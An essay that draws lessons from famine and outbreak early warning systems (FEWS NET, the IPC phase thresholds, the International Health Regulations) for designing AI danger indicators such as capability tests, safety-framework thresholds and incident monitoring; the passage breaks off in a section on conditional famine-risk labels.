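# What humanitarian early warning systems teach about building AI danger indicators

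## What early warning systems and AI danger indicators are

An early warning system measures signs of a coming harm, compares them with set levels and tells people who can act. Governments run such systems for floods, droughts and epidemics. In *AI and Global Food Security*, Curtis, Swanson and Welsh quote the UN's formal definition, which covers preparation for a disaster as well as monitoring and forecasting. Even an accurate forecast doesn't meet that definition if it reaches nobody in time to use it.

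Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have been building comparable systems for AI. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testers check these models for abilities that could do great damage if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Other organisations collect reports of harm that AI systems have already caused. A test score or an incident count becomes an AI danger indicator when somebody uses it to judge how close a serious harm is. These systems are much newer than modern famine warning, which dates from the 1970s and whose failures researchers have documented at length.

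### From indicator to response

Warning systems for very different harms share a chain of five links: indicator, threshold, alert, decision and response.

During a drought, for example, analysts may track the price of sorghum in a district's markets. The price is their indicator, a measured quantity that serves as a sign of danger. They set a threshold in advance, the price at which they move the district into a more serious class. When the price crosses it, they issue an alert, a message to people with money or authority. Those people decide whether to send food, send cash or wait for next month's figures. The response is whatever then reaches the district. For an outbreak, the indicator might be weekly cholera cases. For AI, it might be a model's score on a hacking test, and the response might be a delayed release or tighter security. Real systems combine many indicators and often rely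 on expert judgement instead of a single fixed number, but the steps come in the same order.

In one case from Sudan, warnings led to action. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded forecasting service, issued reports in 2024 on hunger in the Nuba Mountains. Officials at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then Washington's main aid agency, used them to choose which towns and counties should receive food by airdrop. This is an insider's account, from a former USAID adviser quoted in NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), and it doesn't cover what happened after the food was delivered.

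Early warning systems fail more often at prompting action than at predicting crises. Bailey (2013), in *Managing Famine Risk*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, found that famine warning systems predict food crises well but rarely set off early action. His main example is Somalia in 2011, where warnings built up for months before the aid system mobilised. One remedy is to agree on a trigger, which is a threshold tied in advance to a particular action or payment. For example, a donor might agree to release money as soon as rainfall drops below a stated level. This lets people argue about what to do at a calmer time, before anyone knows who will have to pay.

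### What makes a warning good

Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. The lead time needed depends on how long the response takes. American food aid takes months to plan, buy and ship, according to *In Memoriam*, the World Hunger Education Service's tribute to FEWS NET. A month's notice is therefore of little use for shipping grain across an ocean, though it may be plenty for sending cash by mobile phone.

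Warnings with a longer lead time are usually less accurate. In *Recognizing the Famine Early Warning Systems Network*, Funk, Shukla and colleagues describe how the evidence behind a drought forecast changes as the season approaches. Six to eight months out, when analysts have no other evidence, they assume that rainfall will follow its historical pattern. Closer in, they use long-range forecasts and the state of the El Niño cycle, the periodic warming and cooling of the Pacific that shifts rainfall across much of the world. Once the rains start or fail to start, they add measurements of current conditions, which are the most reliable evidence but leave the least time to respond.

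Any rule for issuing warnings can miss a real crisis or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real crises that the rule catches, and specificity is the share of non-crises for which it issues no warning. For a given indicator, lowering the threshold for a warning raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the rule catches more crises and also raises more false alarms.

The base rate, how often the harm occurs among all the cases watched, affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose a service watches 1,000 districts, 20 of which are heading for disaster, using a rule with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. The rule will catch 18 of the 20 but also raise false alarms in 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, about one in six, will be real. If 200 districts were heading for disaster, roughly seven in ten alarms from the same rule would be real.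 When a harm is rare, even a good warning rule can look unreliable, and officials who have sat through several false alarms may stop listening.

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which past cases turned into crises. Famine analysts have decades of cases to check against, but there is no such record for the worst harms that people fear from AI.

### Famine warning

Officials in British India wrote famine codes in the nineteenth century, and donors paid for the first modern warning systems after famine struck the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, in the 1970s. The present arrangements date from 1984 and 1985, when drought and famine hit Ethiopia, Sudan and the Sahel. American food saved many lives, but the World Hunger Education Service says it could have saved more, and prevented mass migration, if it had come earlier. USAID set up FEWS NET in 1985 in response.

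USAID funded the service for four decades, and a private contractor ran it. NPR reports that the Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid suspended it for six months in early 2025. It has belonged to the State Department since 1 July 2025, according to the US Geological Survey's page *Early Warning System for Food Security*. The Survey supplies the service's satellite data, and NASA, the US weather and agriculture agencies and the University of California, Santa Barbara also contribute.

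FEWS NET covers about 30 countries. Its main product is a monthly outlook that estimates how many people will need food aid, looking eight months ahead. It also publishes maps of current and projected hunger, and alerts when a crisis looks likely. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes how analysts produce an outlook. They first define the area and period and describe current conditions. They then write down assumptions about how households' food and income will change, and use these to project how hungry households, and then whole communities, will be. Finally, they list events that would change the forecast, such as a failed rainy season or a spike in conflict. Analysts use models and satellite data in this process, but classify the severity of hunger themselves.

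The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) began in Somalia in 2004 as a common scale of food insecurity, so that one agency's "emergency" would mean the same as another's. It has five phases: Minimal, Stressed, Crisis, Emergency and Famine. In Crisis, for example, households either go short of food or can only just feed themselves by selling things they need to make a living. Famine has numerical criteria for lack of food, malnutrition and deaths.

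The IPC is also a procedure. As FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* explains, a full IPC analysis requires the participating governments, UN agencies and charities to compare their evidence against shared reference tables and agree on the phase. A global partnership oversees the system, and IFPRI's *The IPC expands global partnership to further tackle food insecurity and malnutrition* (2023) reports that four more members joined, including the World Bank and the World Health Organization. According to *CERES* (2026), a proposal for a statistical hunger forecast, the IPC typically publishes only every three to six months for a given country, because field teams have to gather the evidence first.

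FEWS NET uses the same scale but does not wait for the consensus, so it labels its analysis "IPC-compatible". This gives aid agencies a faster second opinion that does not need the affected country's agreement. However, FEWS NET depends on the US government for both its funding and its coverage. In the summer of 2026 it paused its reports on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. The State Department told NPR that coverage had always shifted with "policy priorities", among other things, and that the reports would resume in September.

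When a warning brings aid that prevents a famine, it can look like a false alarm. FEWS NET therefore puts an exclamation mark on its maps over areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without the aid.

### Outbreak surveillance

Disease warning starts in the clinic. Each U.S. state keeps a list of notifiable diseases that doctors and laboratories must report by law. Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful* (2025) describes the process. A patient with symptoms sees a doctor, the doctor sends a specimen to a laboratory, and the laboratory identifies the pathogen and reports it to the state or local health agency. Laboratory confirmation assures the agency that the disease is real, but it delays the warning, and the system misses anyone who never sees a doctor.

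National systems operate under a treaty, the International Health Regulations (IHR), whose current version dates from 2005. It binds 196 countries, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). The CDC, the US public health agency, says the treaty requires every country to be able to detect, assess, report and respond to threats. Each country names an office, its National Focal Point, to handle the reporting. Officials assess a suspicious event using a decision chart in an annex to the treaty, and if the event qualifies, they must notify WHO within 24 hours, according to WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*. The 24 hours start from the assessment, so a country that is slow to assess an outbreak can notify WHO weeks after it begins and still meet the deadline.

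WHO's Director-General then takes advice from outside experts and decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, the treaty's formal alarm. If it is, WHO recommends health measures for countries to take, according to its *International health regulations*. Amendments adopted in 2024 added a higher level, the pandemic emergency, but Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026) notes that the rules bind only states that do not opt out.

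WHO last declared an emergency on 17 May 2026, for an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Director-General's statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), put it in the lower of the two classes. At a briefing three days later, the Director-General said this was the first time anyone in that post had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee, and cited the need for urgent action. In late November, WHO was still revising its recommendations for the Congolese epidemic.

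No treaty obliges governments to report hunger as they must report disease outbreaks. Famine warning relies on analysts who investigate conditions themselves, while outbreak warning relies much more on reports from the affected states.

### The AI counterparts

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous. A common test for hacking is the capture-the-flag exercise, borrowed from the training of human security specialists. Testers hide a string of text in a deliberately flawed computer system and see whether the model can break in and retrieve it. The share of these exercises a model solves is an indicator in the same sense as a grain price.

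AI developers set thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities they test for and what they will do when those capabilities appear. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and ties stronger safeguards to each. Google DeepMind and others also set lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches a capability threshold.

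Governments have built their own testing institutes. Britain opened the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test models from the leading companies, in some cases before release, and publish some of their findings. Such institutes give governments a source of information other than the developer, much as FEWS NET gives aid agencies a source other than the affected country.

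Incident databases record past events in which an AI system caused harm, called incidents. A near miss is an event in which a system could have caused harm but did not. Members of the public submit cases to the AI Incident Database, which held about 1,200 incidents by October 2025, most of them drawn from news reports. The OECD runs a similar monitor.

A capability test can give warning before harm occurs. Like a rainfall reading, it measures a condition that makes harm possible, and whether harm follows depends on who gets hold of the model and how well the targets defend themselves. An incident report is firmer evidence, like a laboratory-confirmed case of a disease, but it arrives after someone has been hurt.

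### Who has drawn the comparison

Several researchers have borrowed from public health. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt the phases of an epidemic to kinds of AI incident, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* applies principles from epidemiology to the same incident data. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, instead propose a reporting system for AI modelled on those in healthcare and transport, and *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research.

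This work is mostly about what happens after release. One reason, according to Gailmard and colleagues, is that many risks depend on context and may appear only once people are using a system, which limits what testing beforehand can achieve. The work therefore offers less to borrow for the tests and thresholds meant to give warning before any harm occurs.

Famine warning is an obvious place to look for lessons about AI danger indicators, but nobody appears to have done so. Writers who connect the two subjects, including Curtis and colleagues and Button, ask how AI can help forecast hunger. Any lesson from famine warning for AI is therefore an inference and needs its own argument. The first reason to try is that the timing is similar. Food crises build slowly, and Bailey observes that the long notice gives governments a chance to act early but also a chance for "prevarication, delay and buck-passing".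 An AI company that gets a dangerous test result before release is in a comparable position, because it has time to act but nothing has yet gone wrong to force it to.

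## Choosing what to measure

How early a warning comes depends on which stage of the harm analysts measure. Drought turns into famine in steps: the rain fails, the harvest is poor, grain prices rise while livestock lose value, families eat less, children become malnourished, and people die. Famine analysts have indicators for every step.

### From failed rains to deaths

| Link | Typical indicators | When the evidence arrives |
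|---|---|---|
| Rain | Sea temperatures and seasonal forecasts, then rainfall estimates from satellites and gauges | From months before the season until the rains end |
| Harvest | Soil moisture, the greenness of vegetation, and an index comparing the water a crop needs with the water it gets | From mid-season to harvest |
| Prices and livestock values | The price of the staple grain, and how much grain a herder can buy by selling one goat | Weekly or monthly, all year |
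| Diet | Household surveys of what people eat and whether they skip meals | Once families have begun to cut back |
| Child malnutrition | The share of young children who are dangerously thin for their height | After weeks of poor diet |
| Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 people per day | After people have died |

The table runs from leading indicators, which change well before the harm, down to late indicators, which change only once the harm has begun.

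Funk and colleagues use Ethiopia's 2015 drought to show how the evidence builds up. In May, the part of the Pacific that forecasters watch for El Niño was more than 1°C warmer than normal. Earlier research had linked El Niño to drought in Ethiopia, and the February-to-May rains had already been poor in many places. A month later, analysts could map unusually dry soil and use water models to project conditions to the end of the season. By harvest time, detailed satellite images of vegetation gave them good evidence of crop and pasture losses, and they could ask whether this was the worst drought in 10 years or in 50. The drought pushed about 11 million Ethiopians into an extreme food crisis.

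An early indicator is uncertain because several things still have to go wrong before the harm occurs. Suppose a forecast of poor rains proves right 60 percent of the time, poor rains ruin the harvest half the time, and a ruined harvest brings severe hunger half the time. At the forecast stage, the chance of severe hunger by this route is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. It rises to 25 percent once the rains have failed and 50 percent once the harvest has failed. A donor who waits for the harvest will spend less on false alarms but will act several months later.

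Death counts are firm evidence, but they come too late to help the people who died. In the Dutch famine of 1944–45, birth weights and the number of births fell first, according to Columbia University. Child deaths rose later, and by March 1945 infant mortality in the major cities was four times its pre-war level. Birth weights would have given an earlier warning, although pregnant women were already going hungry by the time birth weights fell.

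Besides being more certain, late indicators register hunger whatever its cause. *Food Crisis Risk Monitoring* (Vos, Husain and colleagues) attributes most of today's famine-like crises to conflict. A rainfall map can't show that a militia has closed a road, but grain prices beyond the roadblock can. A system that relies only on leading indicators will miss any cause its designers didn't think of.

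Analysts also need local knowledge to interpret a reading. High grain prices usually signal trouble, but in its outlook for West Africa, FEWS NET (2026) found that unusually low cereal prices were reducing the incomes of households that live by selling crops. Satellite data can mislead as well. Button describes an experiment in counting East African cattle in which analysts found none, because the images were taken at noon, when the animals were sheltering under trees. Someone unfamiliar with herding might have concluded that the herds had died or moved away.

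### When indicators disagree

Famine analysts use a method they call convergence of evidence, in which they compare several imperfect measures and look for the conclusion that best fits them all. Funk and colleagues explain that, to assess a drought, analysts compare satellite estimates of rainfall, vegetation and evaporation with reports from the ground. If all of these indicate a failed season, an error in one of them matters less. The method works best when the sources have different weaknesses. Two rainfall estimates from the same satellite can share the same errors, so the second adds less evidence than an independent source would.

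Diet is harder to assess, because nobody can observe food insecurity directly and surveys capture only parts of it. Two common measures, the Food Consumption Score and the Household Dietary Diversity Score, reflect the variety of what people eat. The Household Hunger Scale and the reduced Coping Strategies Index are better at showing whether people have enough. A family living on plain maize porridge could score poorly on the measures of variety but fairly well on the measures of quantity. The Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* concludes that such measures are useful for sorting populations into broad classes of need but inadequate for calculating how much food they lack.

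For an official IPC classification, the participating agencies settle these conflicts in a workshop that typically lasts a week. *Inside the black box* examines 1,849 such assessments in 15 countries between 2019 and 2023. The diet measures were only weakly correlated and often pointed to different levels of hunger. The vast majority of the classifications complied with the IPC's manual, but the manual allows a wide range of classifications for the same evidence. The researchers also used regression to infer how much weight each group gave each measure. The weights varied between groups, and there was some evidence that they changed over time for the same place.

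Some of that variation is sensible. Surveyors ask whether anyone in the household went a whole day and night without eating, and a yes means something different during a religious fast. But a donor comparing two districts can't easily tell whether a difference in phase reflects a difference in hunger or in the habits of the two committees.

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* compared the IPC's official figures with a simple average of the survey measures in nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries. By that comparison, the official figures missed about one in five acutely hungry people, although donors had suspected the committees of inflating them to attract money. Assessments also clustered just below the line at which an area enters the Crisis phase. The survey average is itself only an estimate, but the clustering suggests that groups tend to choose the milder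 reading when the evidence is ambiguous.

### Forecasting from stated assumptions

Indicators describe the present, but aid agencies have to plan for the months ahead. FEWS NET therefore uses scenarios in its outlooks, which are projections from written assumptions. Its *How We Make Projections* describes these scenarios as if-then statements backed by analysis.

A household might earn $60 a month from farm work and spend $40 of it on grain. Analysts assume that the rains will be poor, that farmers will therefore hire fewer labourers, and that traders will raise their prices. If the household's earnings fall by a third, to $40, and the cost of its grain rises by half, to $60, it can afford only two-thirds of the grain it needs, even if it buys nothing else. The analysts repeat the exercise for other types of household and classify the area from the results.

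Specialists check the assumptions. Funk and colleagues explain that, for rainfall, food analysts draft the assumptions, climate scientists correct them against the available evidence, and the food analysts then use the corrected version in the outlook. FEWS NET publishes full outlooks in February, June and October and revises them in the months between. If a forecast turns out wrong, readers can see whether the analysts misjudged the rain, the wages or the prices.

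Each outlook presents a single "most likely" scenario. FEWS NET's *Scenario Development for Food Security Early Warning* (2018) justifies this as a compromise, because decision-makers need estimates many months ahead but too many factors shape hunger for anyone to predict it definitively. A single scenario could hide a less likely disaster, so the outlook also lists events that would change the forecast. According to FEWS NET (2025), analysts announce a "risk of Famine" when they see a moderate likelihood of a credible alternative scenario in which famine would be likely. They classify an area as in famine only when that is the most likely scenario. The separate label lets them warn about a possible catastrophe without claiming to expect it.

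AI evaluators could use a similar label. A developer may think a model will probably not cause serious harm but still see a credible way it could. Reporting only that the model is "below the threshold" would leave out that possibility.

### Hazard and vulnerability

Disaster researchers separate a hazard from the damage it does. *How to bolster food security through global early-warning systems* (Bharadwaj, King and Budimir, 2025) defines a hazard as a potential threat or event that can cause harm. Vulnerability is the tendency of the people and property it reaches to suffer harm, and it includes people's capacity to adapt. Risk depends on the hazard, on vulnerability, and on how many people and how much property the hazard reaches. Vulnerability is the hardest of these to quantify.

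The scenario method accounts for vulnerability by examining household budgets. A neighbour with ten goats faces the same drought as the labourer's household, but can sell the goats to buy grain until the next harvest. FEWS NET therefore tracks both rainfall and how people in each area get their food and income.

A forecast based only on rainfall would have overestimated hunger in Kenya in 2017. The country had three severe droughts in a row in 2016 and 2017, yet about 1.75 million Kenyans were severely hungry in 2017, compared with about 2.8 million in 2011. Researchers whose work Funk and colleagues summarise estimated that 500,000 fewer people needed aid than expected from the past relationship between drought and need, and they interpret this as greater resilience. However, warnings and aid had also improved and the government had intervened in the maize market, so the comparison can't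 separate the effect of lower vulnerability from that of a better response.

Famine monitoring hasn't solved this problem. Vos and colleagues complain that existing systems still give too little weight to the structural vulnerabilities that determine how a shock, such as a jump in world food prices, affects a particular place. People building AI danger indicators can adopt famine monitors' habit of asking who would be hurt, but the gaps in famine monitoring are evidence that the question is hard to answer.

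### A chain for cyberattack

The same approach can be applied to AI-assisted cyberattack, a harm developers already test for. The chain starts with training compute, followed by test scores, trials with people, signs of misuse and finally incidents. It is based on an analogy with famine practice and is not an established scheme.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the earliest indicator because an analyst can estimate it from the planned computer cluster before training starts. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but it doesn't measure hacking ability specifically. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so any fixed figure becomes less informative each year. A large training run is therefore a reason to look more closely, as an unusually warm Pacific is for humanitarian forecasters.

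Scores on hacking tests become available once a model exists. A high score is good evidence of ability under test conditions, but a low score is weaker evidence of inability, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too few attempts. Many exercises also leave out defenders who would detect and respond to an intruder, so success in a test doesn't guarantee success against a well-run company. Once models solve nearly every exercise, their scores no longer show which model is stronger.

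Trials with people measure how much a model adds to what they could do without it. Researchers give the same hacking task to two similar groups, only one of which may use the model, and compare the results. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 50 with it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 38 points, so the model could be nearly irrelevant or a very large help. Such trials are also slow, and they become less relevant as models do more of an attack by themselves, because testers then need to know what an unskilled person could start with a single request.

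Signs of misuse, such as requests for help writing malicious software, come from developers' records. These records show that people are attempting misuse and what they want help with. But a developer can't see what happens on a competitor's service, or on a model that anyone can download and run privately. The number of cases it finds also depends on how thoroughly it searches. If it bans twice as many accounts this quarter, misuse may have doubled, or its staff may have installed a better detector.

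Incidents correspond to deaths in the famine chain. An incident proves that an attack did damage, but investigators may not be able to tell whether AI made the difference, because malicious code written with a model's help can look like any other malicious code. Turning a count of incidents into a rate requires exposure data. Incidents are still worth recording because, like grain prices beyond the roadblock, they can reveal routes to harm that nobody tested for.

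A failed rainy season takes months to become a famine, and analysts can watch it happen. A frontier model also takes months to build and train, but an attacker can start using it the day it is released. Most of the lead time for a cyberattack therefore comes before release, when almost the only evidence is compute and test results.

Evaluators will face conflicting indicators too. A model might solve most of the hacking exercises but barely help novices in a trial. One company could give more weight to the exercises and another to the trial, and both could be following their own policies. The IPC's experience suggests that companies should write down in advance how much weight each kind of evidence will get, and explain any departure from those weights.

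### Capability or risk?

Capability is the easiest of these things to measure well. To estimate the risk directly, an analyst would need something like this:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts by each × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If each of the four estimates could be three times too low, the result could be 81 times too low. A capability test avoids most of this guesswork. A developer can run it before release, an outside tester can repeat it, and both can compare the result with the one for last year's model. A thorough test that finds no ability is especially informative, because nobody can use a model to break into networks if it can't help them do so. These are good reasons to make capability the main indicator.

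One objection to measuring AI's abilities is that they determine only part of the risk. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The 2026 essay calls resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, two countries with access to the same model could suffer very different amounts of damage, just as two districts can with the same rainfall.

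Kapoor and colleagues would keep testing capabilities. Their new research organisation, STABL, plans frequent tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended research, partly to get "early warnings". It also plans to measure specific benefits and harms. They object that most existing tests of progress towards self-improving AI use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work.

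That complaint has less force for hacking than for research. A break-in is easy to verify both in a test and in real life, since the attacker either gets the data or doesn't. Slow organisational change could even make the damage worse, if attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do. A criminal gang can adopt a new tool without a procurement process, whereas a hospital may need a budget, a contract and a weekend of downtime to replace an old server.

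Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing. An attack on an AI system could do more damage once infrastructure depends on it. A hacking score doesn't measure adoption or defences, though both affect how much harm a capable model can do.

AI monitoring is therefore weak on vulnerability, though for cyberattacks the main problem is that existing data isn't connected to model test scores. A capability threshold describes a model, so the model's class stays the same whether hospitals install security updates within a week or leave them for a year. Government agencies already publish lists of software flaws that attackers are exploiting, and security companies study how quickly organisations fix them. An AI warning service could combine this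 data with test scores in one forecast, much as FEWS NET combines household budgets with rainfall.

Suppose attackers usually need 30 days to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack, and a new model cuts that to 2 days. Hospitals that take 20 days to install the update were safe before, but are now open to attack for 18 days. Banks that update within a day are safe in both cases. The model's test score is the same for the hospitals and the banks, so we need to know how long each takes to update to decide whom to warn.

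## Setting thresholds for famine and epidemics

Hunger worsens gradually, but a threshold divides it into classes. A district where 29 percent of young children are dangerously thin is hardly better off than one where 31 percent are, yet under the IPC's rules only the second can be in famine. Where the threshold is set affects how early a warning can come and how often it will be wrong.

### The five phases and the famine line

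IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) contains the cut-offs for each phase. These are the ones for malnutrition and deaths:

| Phase | Typical household | Young children acutely malnourished | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Meets its needs without unusual measures | Under 5% | Under 0.5 |
| 2 Stressed | Has just enough food but struggles to afford other essentials | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 |
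| 3 Crisis | Goes short of food, or sells things it needs to make a living | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 |
| 4 Emergency | Has large food gaps, or avoids them by extreme measures such as selling its land | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99, or more than twice the usual rate |
| 5 Catastrophe/Famine | Has an extreme lack of food after trying everything | 30% or more | 2 or more |

Surveyors count a child under five as acutely malnourished if they weigh far too little for their height or have oedema, a swelling that severe malnutrition can cause. Surveyors leave deaths from violence and accidents out of the death rate because the scale measures hunger.

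An area's phase is the most severe one that at least 20 percent of its people have reached or passed. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 people, 8,000 are in Phase 5, 15,000 in Phase 4 and 30,000 in Phase 3. Only 8 percent are in Phase 5, but 23 percent are in Phase 4 or worse, so the map shows the district in Phase 4 (Emergency). IPC (2024) therefore uses two names for Phase 5, Catastrophe for households and Famine for areas, so the 8,000 people are in Catastrophe even though the district isn't in Famine.

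To be in famine, an area has to meet three criteria at once:

- at least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food
- at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, or from hunger combined with disease.

At the famine threshold of 2 deaths per 10,000 people per day, a city of 500,000 would lose 100 people a day, or about 1.8 percent of its population in three months. A committee of independent experts must review the evidence before anyone publishes a famine classification, and places with incomplete data can receive a weaker version of it. The IPC leaves the public declaration of a famine to governments and international agencies.

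### Where the numbers came from

Before the IPC, aid agencies had no agreed test for famine and argued over the word in crisis after crisis. In 2004, Howe and Devereux's *Famine intensity and magnitude scales* proposed grading famines instead of only asking whether one existed. It separated intensity, how bad conditions are in one place at one time, from magnitude, the total harm done by the whole crisis. The intensity scale ran from 0 to 5, and famine began at level 3. The benchmarks for that level included acute malnutrition of 20 percent and a death rate of 1 per 10,000 people a day.

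An early test of the scale came from Niger, where journalists, aid agencies and officials had disagreed over whether the hunger of 2005 was a famine. Reza, Tomczyk and colleagues (2008), in *Retrospective determination of whether famine existed in Niger, 2005*, used a survey of 4,003 households to determine whether it was. Malnutrition was above 15 percent in four of the eight regions but below 20 percent everywhere. The highest regional death rate was 0.7 per 10,000 people a day. By these measures, Niger had a food crisis rather than a famine.

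But in five regions, more than 20 percent of caregivers of young children reported survival measures, such as selling land or moving the whole household away. Howe and Devereux had listed such behaviour as a sign of famine without stating how common it had to be, so the researchers could only conclude that some areas were close to famine. They also did their survey in September and October, when a large aid effort was already under way and may have kept the numbers below the threshold.

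The World Peace Foundation's *Can we Compare Famines?* describes this scale as the prototype for later ones. The IPC adopted the idea of graded levels with numerical cut-offs, but its famine line is stricter, at 30 percent malnutrition instead of 20 and 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day instead of 1. A district with 25 percent malnutrition and 1.5 deaths per 10,000 a day would meet both of the 2004 benchmarks for famine, but the IPC would put it in Emergency (Phase 4). The IPC cites WHO guidance and Young and Jaspars's *Review of Nutrition and Mortality Indicators for the IPC* (2009) for its malnutrition and death-rate cut-offs. For example, Phase 4 begins at 15 percent malnutrition, the level that WHO called critical.

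Nothing in the biology of starvation changes at exactly 30 percent or 2 deaths. The World Peace Foundation says the people who run these systems would readily call famine an "arbitrary threshold". An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if everyone uses the same one, as with a speed limit.

The IPC's phases grade only intensity. Maxwell, Khalif and colleagues argue in *Determining Famine* (2020) that this is too narrow, and that analysts should also consider a crisis's size, duration and geographical spread. Suppose a district of 50,000 people has 2.1 deaths per 10,000 people a day for a month, and a region of 5 million has 1.5 for a year. About 315 people die in the district and about 274,000 in the region. If the other criteria are met, the district is in Famine and the region is in Emergency, a less severe phase. A donor who looks only at the phase could prioritise the district even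 though far more people are dying in the region.

### Waiting for the death rate

Somalia's surveys of July 2011 show how requiring all three criteria can delay a finding of famine. Surveyors measured malnutrition and deaths at 16 locations in the south. According to FEWS NET's *Famine in Somalia*, malnutrition exceeded 30 percent in 11 of the 16, but the death rate exceeded the famine threshold in only five areas. The UN declared famine in parts of the south on 20 July, the first declaration there since 1991–92. A rule based on malnutrition alone would have covered about twice as many places.

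We would expect this gap, because deaths usually rise later than malnutrition. Some of the places with high malnutrition in July might never have reached the death-rate threshold, and we can't tell from a single round of surveys how long the others would have taken. Still, under the full rule, no area can be classified as currently in famine until its death rate reaches that threshold.

The way surveyors measure deaths adds to the delay. They usually ask families about deaths over roughly the past 90 days and calculate an average daily rate. If the rate was 1 death per 10,000 people a day for the first 60 days and then jumped to 3 for the last 30, the average is (60 × 1 + 30 × 3) ÷ 90, or about 1.7. That is below the famine threshold of 2, although the current rate is 3.

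Requiring evidence on food and deaths as well as malnutrition makes analysts much less likely to mistake another emergency for famine. A measles outbreak or dirty water can make children dangerously thin even where there is enough food, and aid workers would then need vaccines or clean water more than grain.

The IPC answers the criticism that its scale is slow by saying that nobody should wait for Phase 5. Its manual describes the response to a famine as "de facto, a late response" and calls for urgent action to save lives in Phase 4. Analysts can also project a famine before the current figures reach the thresholds. This defence is fair, but it depends on donors taking Phase 4 seriously. In Somalia, strong warnings had not brought an adequate response before the famine.

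The same gap between indicators exists now in two camps for displaced people in South Darfur, Sudan. *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026), a joint release of 27 November by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Food Programme, reports that malnutrition in the camps is already above the famine threshold. That alone is not enough to classify them as in famine.

### One death rate for every country

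The epidemiologist L.H. Lumey of Columbia University and colleagues have also criticized the death-rate criterion in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They argue that the IPC's mortality thresholds were designed for rural Africa and don't suit middle-income cities, according to Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul*. Their main example is the Dutch famine of 1944–45. Infant mortality rose fourfold and deaths among children aged one to four rose sevenfold, but the rates still would not have met the IPC's famine threshold for young children of 4 deaths per 10,000 a day.

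A single threshold is difficult to apply because places start from different death rates. A city with good hospitals might normally have 0.2 deaths per 10,000 people a day, and a poor rural district 0.5. To reach a threshold of 2, deaths would have to quadruple in the district but rise tenfold in the city. A famine could therefore kill many people in the city and still leave it below the threshold.

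The critics also had Gaza in mind. The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* counts 522 days between the first evidence of famine there, in March 2024, and the official designation on 22 August 2025. This gap shows how long people can argue about whether a place has crossed a threshold. It doesn't measure the delay caused by the death-rate threshold, because food supplies rose and fell during those months and good data were scarce.

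Lumey and colleagues suggest using earlier signs, such as falling birth weights, and looking at increases in deaths within particular age groups. But measuring an increase requires a reliable record of normal deaths, which the critics themselves note is usually missing in war zones. A relative measure could also be unfair. If famine meant a fourfold rise in deaths, the city would qualify at 0.8 deaths per 10,000 people per day, while the rural district would have to reach 2. Two places with the same death rate could be classified differently, and the poorer one would need a higher rate to get the same attention.

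Supporters of a common scale also argue that it limits political influence. Our World in Data, a research publication, credits the IPC's criteria with making famine declarations more objective and therefore less political. *Rapid analysis of previous famines*, a review published by the British government, warns that a contested definition leaves aid agencies open to political bias and to manipulation of nutrition data. If each country had its own threshold, a government that wanted to deny a famine could dispute the threshold as well as the evidence. The World Peace Foundation's *Trajectories into Famine* accepts the case for standard measures but warns that treating all famines as the same can contribute to failures of warning and response.

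The IPC already compromises in Phase 4, where an area can meet the mortality cut-off either at 1 death per 10,000 or at more than twice its usual rate. Phase 5 has only the fixed number. Adding a relative test to Phase 5 for places with good records would help with cities like wartime Amsterdam while keeping the common threshold. It would also give governments another figure to dispute, so the IPC would need to agree on the normal death rate before a crisis began.

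### A conditional warning in Baidoa

A threshold for current conditions doesn't cover a danger that depends on next month's weather, so analysts use the label "risk of famine" for it. According to the IPC's fact sheet, the label doesn't change an area's phase or include an estimate of how many people face the risk.

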